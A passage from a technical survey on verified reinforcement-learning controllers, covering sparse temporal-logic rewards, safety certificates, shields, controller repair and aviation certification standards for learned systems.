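| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
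| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, but by less than three percentage points in six of them. The hand-written reward beat the graded monitor in nine. On small grids, distance is a poor measure of progress because it ignores obstacles, so Adalat and Belardinelli often used true-or-false signals there. The scoring may favour the graded monitor, since task completion for the pole on a cart is the average of the same two quantities that the monitor rewards.

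The monitor provably computes a formula's degree of satisfaction correctly, but a policy with a higher average degree can be less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy keeps the pole within 0.02 radians of upright in half of its runs and drops it immediately in the other half. Its average value for "always balanced" is about 0.45. A second policy lets the pole lean by up to 0.15 radians but never drops it, and its average value is 0.28. The first policy therefore scores higher, although it fails in half of its runs.

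### Learning more from each attempt

Counterfactual replay leaves the reward unchanged and reuses the rover's experience. Suppose the rover has just completed a tour, wanders off and re-enters B by chance. The automaton now requires A next, so the move earns nothing. But the program can use the automaton's rules to calculate that the same move would have completed a tour if the automaton had required B next. It can therefore update the table for that case too, and for every other automaton state.

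*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) combines Q-learning with imagined transitions. These do not change the best policy. The rover's movements do not depend on the automaton, so an imagined transition has the same probabilities as a real one, and Q-learning can learn from transitions that its current policy would not have produced. The proof covers tabular Q-learning but not neural networks.

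In one experiment, a robot on an eight-by-eight frozen lake had to keep returning to either of two camps without falling into a hole. It moved in the intended direction only a third of the time. With counterfactual replay, the learner converged after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran each experiment 100 times and used PRISM to calculate the exact probability that the learned policies satisfied the specification, which is better evidence than a count of rewards.

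They also tried a reward that grows with the number of accepting states a run has visited, so that a few early visits count for little. In a simulated office, training with this reward alone took 96.8 seconds to find the best policy. Adding counterfactual replay reduced that to 27.5 seconds, even though each training step took longer.

Their guarantee still depends on suitable rewards and discount factors. When they set the reward too high or γ too low in a small test world, the learner settled on a worse policy. To help engineers choose these values, they give the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability as an upper bound on the expected number of accepting visits before a run gets stuck. But this bound fails for some systems. Suppose a run returns to an accepting start whenever a coin lands tails, and gets stuck after 20 heads in a row. It will visit the start about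 a million times on average, but the bound for its 21 states and smallest probability of 0.5 is only 42. A reward based on 42 would make this run look almost perfect, even though it eventually gets stuck.

Counterfactual replay does not help if the rover has never reached B, because replaying its experience with a different automaton state cannot add an event that never happened.

Hindsight relabelling can help in that case by changing the goal. A car that was supposed to park at one spot and stopped at another has failed, but its run shows how to reach the second spot. The program stores the run again with the second spot as the goal, and a neural network can generalise from many such runs to the real goal. An ordinary LTL proposition such as "at A" has no coordinates to change. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, therefore use a first-order temporal logic for finite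 runs, in which the goal is an arithmetic condition such as

(x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r².

One study combined relabelling with counterfactual replay and tested each method 20 times on four simulated parking tasks. Ordinary training failed completely on the harder tasks. Counterfactual replay worked well with longer formulas but less well when the goal was hard to find, and relabelling alone gave mixed results. On one of the hardest tasks, only the combination learned to succeed.

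Olivieri and colleagues give no proof that relabelling preserves the best policy, and Adalat and Belardinelli note that it may bias value estimates. For example, suppose an action on slippery ground takes the rover to a certain cell only when it slips, one time in twenty. If the program makes that cell the goal only in the runs that ended there, the action will seem to reach it every time. The learner then overestimates how reliably the action reaches the cell, which is a serious error when the question is how often a controller fails.

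### Planning with a learned model

A learner that records the outcomes of its actions can plan a route to a goal it has never reached. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) do this with a program that also tracks the learner's uncertainty, as a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. Before each action, the program repeatedly draws a model from this distribution and simulates possible futures in it, together with the automaton. It can favour an action because it leads towards the goal or because its result would be informative. After the real action, the program updates the distribution.

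The experiments compared the planner with software by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which learns without a model. On a slippery ten-by-ten grid, a robot had to visit three goals in order. The planner converged after 75 episodes and then succeeded 99.81% of the time, while the other method took 125 episodes and succeeded 99.50% of the time. With two goals and an area to avoid, the planner succeeded 99.41% of the time and the other method 96.78%. The planner does more computation per step, which episode counts do not include.

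Much of the gain came from intermediate rewards. Without them, the planner succeeded in only 5.67% of trials after 75 episodes and took 175 episodes to converge. The automaton also contributed. A standard planner that did not track the automaton's state succeeded in 7.84% of trials.

Hau and Abate cite the 1999 result for these rewards, but the proof does not cover their algorithm as printed. They give a positive potential to intermediate automaton states that the run has not yet visited in the current round. The program adds the extra reward before it removes the new state from the unvisited list, so the state has a positive potential when the run enters it and none when the run leaves. The terms therefore do not cancel, and the robot keeps a bonus for each new stage. This did no visible harm in the experiments, but it could make a policy that quickly completes the early stages and then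 fails look better than a slower, more reliable one.

Even with a correct potential, the planner's simulations only approximate the best action given its current beliefs. If the starting distribution gives almost no weight to a sensor fault, the planner will mostly ignore the fault until it happens.

### Learning to predict success

For some tasks, an automaton is huge or does not exist. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces it with a neural network that reads the run so far and predicts whether the robot will satisfy the requirement. The policy receives the current state and the predictor's internal features, which serve as the policy's memory of the run.

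One test required a simulated four-legged robot to keep visiting two places, go to a third whenever it touched a fourth, and avoid a forbidden area and a patrolling robot. The new method earned an average reward of 0.091, while two methods that were given the automaton earned 0.072 and 0.057. But the new method was the slowest to converge because it received no intermediate rewards.

In another test, a robot on a grid had to perform one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times. No finite automaton can count without limit, and one that counts only to 15 needs 137 states. Four of five training runs learned to do each errand nine times, and the fifth learned to do each once. The best method with an automaton learned to do each errand twice.

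Brozovich and colleagues prove that a policy with access to the predictor's features can do as well as one with access to the automaton. The theorem assumes that the predictor is accurate to within ε, and that for any given robot position, the success probabilities from any two automaton states differ by more than 4ε. The second assumption fails when rewards are sparsest, because a robot that never succeeds has a success probability of 0 from every automaton state, so the predictor cannot distinguish the states. The theorem also shows only that a good policy exists, not that training will find it.

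The training method also changes the objective. It weights a run with total reward R by exp(10R), so that rare successes count for more. If a run can earn only 0 or 1, this does not affect which policy is best. But if a run can earn 2, a policy that earns 2 once in a thousand runs and 0 otherwise scores 22 times as high as one that always earns 1. The weighting encouraged the grid robot to attempt longer sequences, but an engineer would not want an aircraft controller to learn to take such risks.

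### Training scores and failure rates

All of these experiments ran in simulation, and most did not measure the probability of satisfying the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues treat smoothed, discounted returns above 0.8 as evidence of a high satisfaction probability, but only the starting state varies at random. Hau and Abate score endless tasks by counting visits to accepting states in runs of limited length, with a maximum of 200 steps for keeping a pole upright.

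The success rates are also far below what a safety case requires. A rate of 99.81% means one failure in about 530 attempts, which is worse than the protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands, and very far from a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Shao and Kwiatkowska avoid sampling error by computing exact probabilities, but this requires a complete model of a small grid.

Repeated training runs measure how often a training method succeeds, not how reliable any one controller is. If a method succeeds in five training runs out of five, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. An engineer may not mind, because they can train many controllers, keep the best and test it on new test runs.

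Controllers also violate requirements during training. Hau and Abate added a check that rejects an action if the learned model predicts too high a probability of breaking the requirement at the next step. This reduced the average number of violations over 40 training episodes from 21.5 to 18.7. Each violation could be a crash if the training took place on a real vehicle instead of in a simulator.

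### What each remedy preserves

In the table, the original optimum is the best policy under the unmodified logical reward. Whether that policy is also the best for the formula depends on the discount factor.

| Remedy | Is the original optimum preserved? | Does the proof cover neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Exactly, if the potential meets the conditions | Yes for the ranking of policies, but not for whether training finds the best one |
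| Heuristic dense rewards | Not in general | There is no proof |
| Differentiable rewards | Within a bound, but the published bound fails for some discount factors | The bound is meant for any policy, but does not cover training |
| Counterfactual replay | Exactly | No, only Q-learning with a table |
| Hindsight relabelling | Not in general | There is no proof |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | Not in general, because the planner optimises for its current beliefs | No |
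| Graded monitors | Not in general | The proof covers only the monitor's calculation |
| Learned predictors | Exactly under strong assumptions, but exponential weighting can change the objective | Only if the predictor is accurate enough, and not for training |

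## Controllers trained with certificates or run behind shields

Remedies for sparse rewards help a learner find a good policy, but its safety still depends on how well the training went. To get a guarantee, an engineer can instead train the controller together with a function that proves it safe, check it against a control rule already proved safe, or block its dangerous actions while it runs. All three methods need a model of the physical system.

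### A certificate checked by hand

A certificate function V assigns a number to every state. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step, which shows that the system settles at the target. A barrier function shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state. It is at most β in every starting state and at least α > β in every unsafe state, and the system can never move from a state with V ≤ β to one with V > β.

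Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two for tasks in which a system must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way. Their certificate has to meet three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state, where α > β.
- V falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 at each step from any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

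The drifting craft with a weak rudder is simple enough to check by hand. Its next error is x′ = 1.1x + u. The controller sets u = −0.6x, but the rudder limits the correction to 1 in either direction. In this example, the craft starts within 9 metres of the line, must always stay less than 12 metres from it, and must come within 0.1 metres of it. With V(x) = |x|, β = 9 and α = 12, the first two conditions hold immediately.

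The third condition has two cases. When |x| is at most 1.67, the rudder can deliver the full correction and the error halves, so V falls by 0.5|x|, which is at least 0.05 anywhere outside the goal. When |x| is between 1.67 and 9, the rudder is at its limit and the next error is 1.1|x| − 1, so V falls by 1 − 0.1|x|, which is at least 0.1. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.05.

Since V starts at 9 or less and decreases by at least 0.05 per step, the craft must reach the goal within 178 steps. It actually needs at most 27. Every condition in the proof concerns a single step, so the proof doesn't require following the craft all the way to the goal.

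If the engineer allows starts up to 11 metres away, the third condition fails, because an error of 11 metres grows to 11.1. No other certificate or controller would help, since beyond 10 metres even the largest correction is too weak to stop the error from growing.

### Training against a verifier

For a system with several state variables, a neural network can represent V. Mandal and colleagues start with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and then repeat three steps:

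1. They train the controller and the certificate together until both meet the conditions, with a small margin, at every sampled state.
2. A verifier checks the conditions over all states.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add states close to it to the training data and resume training.

The loop ends when the verifier finds no counterexample or the time runs out.

In this loop, the learner can work out which way to steer from a single sampled state, whereas a sparse reward would give it no information until the craft reached its goal. Suppose the craft is 2 metres off the line and an untrained controller applies no correction. The next error is 2.2 metres, so V rises by 0.2 when it should have fallen, and the loss at this state is a little over 0.2. Steering 0.1 further towards the line would lower the loss by 0.1.

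Some samples still provide no training signal, because the third condition applies only where V(x) ≤ β. The certificate network could therefore avoid most of the penalty by giving nearly every state a value above β. Only the starting states prevent this, because their values must be at most β, so Mandal and colleagues make sure that the training data include enough of them. The loss also requires the next state for each sample, which the model provides.

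They tested the method on a version of the spacecraft docking problem with four state variables. The controller had two layers of 20 units, and the certificate had two layers of 30. The spacecraft had to dock without breaking the speed limit, however long it took. Larger original controllers were not always safer. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, one with two layers of 32 units obeyed the limit in only 5% of runs, one with two layers of 64 obeyed it in all of them, and one with two layers of 200 obeyed it in 92%.

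The basic method produced a verified certificate only once, for starting positions within a metre of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe states, so that the network had less to learn. This extended the region to three metres, but at four metres every attempt exceeded the 12-hour limit.

Certificates can be chained to cover more distant starts. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby, the second brings it from further away into the region that the first certificate covers, and so on. Five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away in each direction and took just over nine hours. In the competition's docking benchmark, the spacecraft starts about 100 metres away or more, but the competition requires safety for only 40 seconds and does not require docking.

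These proofs require V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. Training aims for a drop of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, but the verifier accepts the smaller one. Since 10⁻⁷ is about the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, rounding inside the verifier could affect the result.

### Certificates for random disturbances

When gusts or slips can push a system off course, V may rise at some steps even under a good controller. A supermartingale certificate requires only that V fall on average. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) requires V to be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 in the starting states and at least λ in the unsafe states. At every state outside the goal where V ≤ λ, the expected value of V after the next step must be at least ε below its current value.

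The system then reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. For example, suppose λ = 10. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and does not rise. Since V is never negative, the average would exceed 1 if V reached 10 in more than a tenth of the runs. At least 90% of runs are therefore safe.

Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound. V can rise only a limited amount per step, so it takes at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. If the expected value of V shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. With λ = 100, γ = 0.99 and N = 198, the bound falls from 1% to 0.14%.

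In their experiment, an agent with two state variables had to cross a floor of nine rooms under random disturbances without touching the walls. Training one policy for the whole task produced no guarantee. They then split the task into trips between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each. Nine trips passed verification, with guaranteed success probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route used three of them, and multiplying their probabilities gives a guaranteed success probability of 33% for the whole task. The plotted runs of these policies never touched a wall, so the true probability may be much higher than the proved one.

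Chaining is a more serious problem for a task that never ends. If disturbances are bounded and the proof covers all of them, the rover's tour needs only two certificates, one for the trip from A to B and one for the trip back. Each trip ends where the next may begin, so the rover can alternate forever. But if each trip succeeds only with probability 0.999, the guaranteed probability of completing a thousand trips is about 37%, and for an unlimited number it is 0.

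These certificates are consistent with the theorem that no learner can guarantee an infinite-horizon requirement from finite data when the transition probabilities are unknown. Žikelić and colleagues instead take the dynamics and the disturbance distribution as given.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function shows convergence to one target, but a vehicle usually has to follow many paths. A contraction certificate instead shows that any two runs of the closed loop move closer together. If two drifting craft under the unlimited controller are 3 metres apart, they are 1.5 metres apart after one step, wherever they are.

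To follow a planned path p with planned control u_p, the craft can apply u = π(x) − π(p) + u_p. Under the model, the gap between the craft and the plan then shrinks from x − p to 1.1(x − p) − 0.6(x − p) = 0.5(x − p). With more variables, the ordinary distance can grow for a while even when the controller is working, so the certificate uses a different measure of distance, which a second network learns.

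*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) builds the verifier into training. At each training step, a program computes bounds that hold over a whole region of states, and the loss measures how far these bounds are from proving contraction. Once the loss reaches zero, the region is certified without a search for counterexamples. For ten state variables, the program has to bound a matrix with 100 entries. A theorem about such matrices reduces the number of cases to check from more than 10³⁰, one for each combination of the entries' extreme values, to 1,024.

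Training a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, using two networks, each with two layers of 32 units. The certified region extends 10 metres from the centre in every direction and includes velocities up to 5 metres per second along each axis and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

That region is much larger than the starting sets in the verification competition, but the guarantee is also different, because the proof of contraction applies only while the quadrotor stays inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that it stays there, and in simulation some runs left and came back. The researchers also left limits on the control inputs to future work, and the weak rudder shows how much such limits can matter.

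With the paper's constants, an error in ordinary distance could grow by a factor of √50, or about seven, before it shrinks, and the bound falls below the initial error only after about 20 seconds. For a quadrotor that should hover at the centre of the region, the nearest boundary is the tilt limit of 0.39 radians, so by the paper's simplest bound, the initial error has to be below 0.39/√50 ≈ 0.056. If everything else is exact, the position error must be less than 6 centimetres. The simulations suggest that the quadrotor probably tolerates much larger errors, but a certified region 20 metres wide does not mean that every start in it is safe.

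### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but retraining may introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only the actions that cause the problem. The method uses controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one fixed action in each. A verifier does not have to approximate such a controller, and a small circuit can override it in chosen cells.

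The dangerous action may come well before the violation. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared is 9 metres from a wall and travelling at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so changing its action now cannot help. A second earlier it was 19 metres away, and braking there would have worked. The repair program therefore computes the reachable states forwards until it finds a violation, then looks for a safe alternative action. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again, requiring the alternative to stay safe for one step longer. Different violations may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that fixes them all.

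The table shows the results for three docking controllers. The last column gives the estimated circuit needed to correct every cell from which one step could be unsafe, including cells the spacecraft would never reach.

| Controller | Safe in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Time | Extra circuit elements | Without reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 min | 50 | 92,000 |
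| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 min | 0 | 87,000 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 min | 6,400 | 120,000 |

All three proofs hold until the spacecraft has docked, from a starting region that includes the one used in the competition. No tool in the competition could verify the full docking benchmark, which uses an ordinary neural network as its controller. Kresse and colleagues could not verify that controller either, so their progress comes partly from choosing one that is easier to analyse.

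In a third benchmark, a car had to steer around two obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The repair does not show whether the original controller had a rare fault in those cells or the verifier's bounds were too wide.

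A controller can be made safer without getting worse at its task. In a cruise-control benchmark, the average reward of five controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair.

### Transferring a proof to a network

VerSAILLE, the method Teuber and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks, transfers a safety proof from a control envelope to a network. Engineers have proved many such envelopes safe, often in differential dynamic logic, which can describe programs and continuous motion together. Cruise control is a simpler example of how the transfer works.

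Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at speed v, with a gap p between them, and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It can still avoid a collision if p is greater than v²/10, and this condition is the invariant. The envelope permits an action if the invariant will still hold when the controller next acts, say half a second later. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car may coast if the gap is more than 15 metres, because the gap shrinks by 5 metres while it coasts and by another 10 while it brakes. With a gap of 12 metres, it has to brake at 2.85 metres per second squared or more.

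A program turns the envelope into a formula for which actions are permitted in each state. A network verifier then checks whether the network's output satisfies this formula in every state where the invariant holds. If it does, the car is safe after one interval and, by induction, after any number of intervals. Errors in the verifier's bounds cannot accumulate because each check covers only one interval.

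Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and v²/10 is not linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate the curve with straight lines, use the verifier to find regions that might contain violations, and check each region against the exact formula. The network is linear within each region, so the exact check stays small.

The two cruise-control networks had two and four layers of 64 units. Analysing a network for gaps of up to 100 metres took between 53 and 144 seconds. The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs. Retraining it twice, with about 13% of the runs starting in the regions where it had failed, made it safe except at gaps below 8 centimetres, where an emergency brake could take over. For comparison, the best conventional reachability tool needed 711 seconds to prove safety over a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the same states.

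### Proofs that survive rounding

These proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, found that even a correct envelope may leave no room for rounding. The cruise-control envelope relied on the car being able to brake at exactly its maximum rate. A car closing at 10 metres per second with just over 10 metres to spare would hit the car ahead if it braked at 4.99 metres per second squared instead of 5, because it would need 10.02 metres to avoid a collision.

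The simplest example is a robot that can move towards a wall or stand still, but not reverse. When it touches the wall, its only safe speed is exactly zero, and any rounding error in the wrong direction causes a collision. Stopping earlier only postpones this, since further errors can keep pushing the robot forward. If the robot can reverse, it can choose a speed that keeps it clear of the wall even after the largest possible error.

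Teuber and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player picks the action and an opponent then picks the error. An envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. They revised the cruise-control envelope to make it robust, then verified the network for any error of up to 1 in the commanded acceleration. Verification took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. For the two collision-avoidance networks that had passed the earlier test, it took 27 minutes instead of 19 for one and 19 instead of 16 for the other.

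Another program then generates fixed-point code whose rounding error provably stays within the limit. Generating the code took one and a half to two hours per network. The proof then largely applies to the network on the chip as well. The error limit can also cover inaccurate sensors and brakes, if engineers know how inaccurate they are.

### Shields

A shield checks each action while the controller runs and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The check doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size. The formula from a control envelope can serve as a shield. If the network's output fails the check, the car brakes fully instead.

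For a finite model, a program can compute the shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states, then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. In the unmarked states, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

On the rover's grid, the program first marks the trap. In each of the four cells next to it, three actions could end in the trap, either directly or through a slip, but moving in the opposite direction from the trap is safe. The program therefore marks no other cells, and the shield blocks 12 of the 96 combinations of cell and action. A rover behind this shield never enters the trap, whatever policy it follows.

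During training, the shield prevents crashes and makes the reward easier to choose. It rules out the reckless policies that a discounted reward can favour, so the reward only has to encourage progress. But the shield does not produce progress. A shielded rover that has never reached B is safe but may still spend all its time pushing against a wall.

Blocking actions also limits exploration. If the model is too pessimistic and the shield blocks a harmless action, the learner can never learn that the action is safe. The learner may also come to rely on the shield. If the shield replaces every proposed move into the trap with a safe one, the learner may never learn that its own choice was bad, and its policy may be dangerous without the shield.

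How much a shield reduces performance depends on how cautious its model is. A car closing at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A shield that assumes only 5, to allow for a wet road, intervenes at 90 metres even on a dry one. On the grid, if the only route to B ran alongside the trap, a shield that allowed no risk would make the task impossible. Allowing a small risk at each step solves this for a short mission, but not for an unlimited one.

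Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired controller as close to a shield that engineers compute in advance and build into the circuit. They also describe other designs that combine verification with a fallback. In one, offline verification finds the regions where the shield must be active. In another, a high-performance controller may act only in states from which a simpler controller can certainly recover.

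### A small controller for a large planner

Some robots plan their movements with generative models that have millions of parameters, far too many for a verifier to handle. Nath and colleagues verify only a second network, which has at most 100 units and keeps the robot close to the plan. Its only inputs are the differences between the robot's state and the next few points of the plan, so it needs no information about the task.

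The planner produces plans in advance. For each one, a verifier computes every state the robot could reach while following it from a range of starting states, under any disturbance up to a fixed limit. If all these states are safe and the robot ends at the goal, the plan goes into a library. In operation, the robot follows the certified plan that best matches what the planner would have done.

The guarantee therefore covers the plans in the library, not the planner itself. It holds over a finite horizon, and only if the engineer knows where the obstacles are when the verifier runs. A new obstacle could make every stored plan unsafe. The design works best where the surroundings are predictable and the hard part is choosing among many acceptable routes.

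### Is the hazard easier to model than the task?

All these methods rely on a model, and several also require the set of states that are still safe to be known in advance. Kresse and colleagues object that methods that look only one step ahead shift the difficulty to finding a safe region. One reply is that engineers need to model only the hazard, which may be much simpler than the task. For example, a shield for a car requires a model of how fast the car can stop, but not of which route is quickest or what passengers find comfortable.

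The cruise-control repairs show how much knowing a safe region helps. The table gives average repair times for gaps of up to 30 metres.

| What the program knows or may do | Time |
|---|---|
| It knows only that a collision is unsafe | 163 s |
| It also records the states it finds to be lost | 29 s |
| It starts with some of the lost states | 11 s |
| It records lost states, and may only correct by braking fully | 5 s |
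| It starts with the exact set of lost states | 3 s |

The program can therefore find the safe region itself, but doing so has a drawback. For gaps of up to 100 metres, the drawback was too great unless the engineers supplied either the exact region or the advice to brake. Every version also used the equations of motion, so the result answers only the part of the objection about the safe region.

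Cruise control also supports the reply about simple hazards, since the envelope has two variables and does not cover comfort or fuel. However, the model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so it leaves out the most familiar danger of following another car, which is that the car ahead brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one metre apart. The invariant holds because the gap is not closing. If the car ahead then brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the car behind does the same half a second later, the car behind needs an initial gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision. Engineers can add braking to the model, but they then have to decide how hard other drivers might brake.

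In collision avoidance, the hazard is the other aircraft, and the proofs for the two networks that passed hold only while that aircraft flies level. The reply hardly applies to docking, because proving that the spacecraft arrives requires a model of the whole task. The docking proofs were still possible because the equations of relative motion in orbit are well known.

The objection is strongest when the model has to be learned from data. Hau and Abate's safety check, which used a learned model, prevented only a small share of the violations during training. A hazard that never occurred in the data is missing from the learned model, so a shield computed from that model will not block actions that lead to the hazard.

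## Certification rules and operating records of learned controllers

An engineer who has a proof, a shield or a long test record still has to persuade a regulator to accept it. Most software rules date from a time when people designed every line of a program, and as of December 2026 regulators are still working out what to require of a trained network. Some learned systems are already in use, so there are operating records to examine.

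### Tracing requirements to code

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the American and European authorities both accept. A safety assessment first gives each piece of software a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. Much of this evidence links each requirement for the aircraft to requirements for a system, then to requirements for software, and finally to particular lines of code. Reviewers must be able to follow these links in both directions.

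According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, training breaks the links between a system's requirements and its implementation. Nobody can trace one of a network's thousands of weights back to a requirement such as "stay 500 feet away from other aircraft".

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. If no test reaches a branch that runs only when the landing gear is compressed, the measurement shows that the branch is untested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this check is useless for a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

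The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. Developers must use a sound proof method, justify every assumption, and still run some tests on the real hardware. A neural network verifier could meet these conditions in principle. But developers who want proofs to replace coverage measurements must also show that their requirements are complete, which is difficult for a trained network. For instance, the properties that Katz and colleagues checked on the collision-avoidance networks don't specify the right advice for most situations.

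### What aviation regulators accept instead

Much of the evidence that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects from developers now concerns data rather than code. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its guidance requires developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent them. Developers must also test the network on independent data and give a numerical bound on how well it generalises to new inputs. If a camera system's training images contain no snow, for example, the developers can collect images with snow or exclude snow from the operating conditions.

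Regulators also want the network to stop learning before it enters service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Developers may retrain a learned system on data collected in service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA treats systems that learn in flight as a research topic and a lower priority.

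The two authorities disagree about how much weight to give the development process. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on process. The FAA would rather have developers set requirements for measurable properties of the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. The National Research Council has likewise doubted that a demanding process reliably produces good software. But the FAA's list also includes the completeness of the data, so assessors would still have to examine how the developers trained the network.

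SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to supervised learning before deployment, and to level C and below. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June 2026 to the end of December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

Level C is also roughly the highest level at which testing can demonstrate the allowed failure rate. Guidance for large aircraft allows a major failure, the kind associated with level C, about once in 100,000 flight hours. Authorities do not apply such rates directly to software, but by the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough to demonstrate this rate. A hundred aircraft flying around the clock would need about four months. Demonstrating the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures would take them ten thousand times as long.

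### Reinforcement learning and the draft rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. EASA (2026) classifies systems by the role people play, from assistance (Level 1) and cooperation (Level 2) to advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore excludes controllers that fly without supervision and those trained by reinforcement learning.

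In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper, which is guidance rather than regulation, that discusses reinforcement learning and Level 3. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that as of September the agency had not yet responded to the comments on its regulatory proposal.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | In use | Not considered |
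| EASA's regulatory proposal | Comments closed in March | To come later |
| EASA's draft concept paper | Comments closed in August | Included |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due at the end of December | Left to a second issue; a study of the gaps is due in June 2027 |

Rules about training data are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, so an assessor can look for errors and gaps. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, and a reward takes the place of the right answers. An assessor would have to examine the simulator, the reward and how the learner explored. If the reward is sparse, even a very large set of training data may contain very few successes.

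Developers might try to get around the exclusion by recording a reinforcement-learned policy's actions and training a second network to imitate them. Training the second network would be supervised learning, but its training labels would be no better than the original policy.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

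*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sketches an argument for level A assurance of a neural network trained by supervised learning. It uses the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA are exploring as an alternative to the usual standards. Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves that way (correctness), and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The framework does not require them to link each requirement to each weight, but they must still find evidence of innocuity, which the FAA calls the largest challenge for AI.

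### A monitor and a simple fallback

Developers can also put a shield or a similar monitor between the network and the machine, with a simple controller as the fallback. Regulators call this runtime assurance. The monitor and fallback are ordinary software, so developers can trace and test them in the usual way.

The FAA lists runtime assurance as a research topic and asks whether the monitor's model is correct, how confident anyone can be in the fallback, and why the fallback isn't the main controller if it can guarantee safety. The last question is easy to answer for a car, because braking to a stop is usually safe but doesn't get passengers to their destination. An aircraft's fallback has to keep the aircraft flying and eventually land it. If a conventional controller can do this well, the network has to perform substantially better to justify using it.

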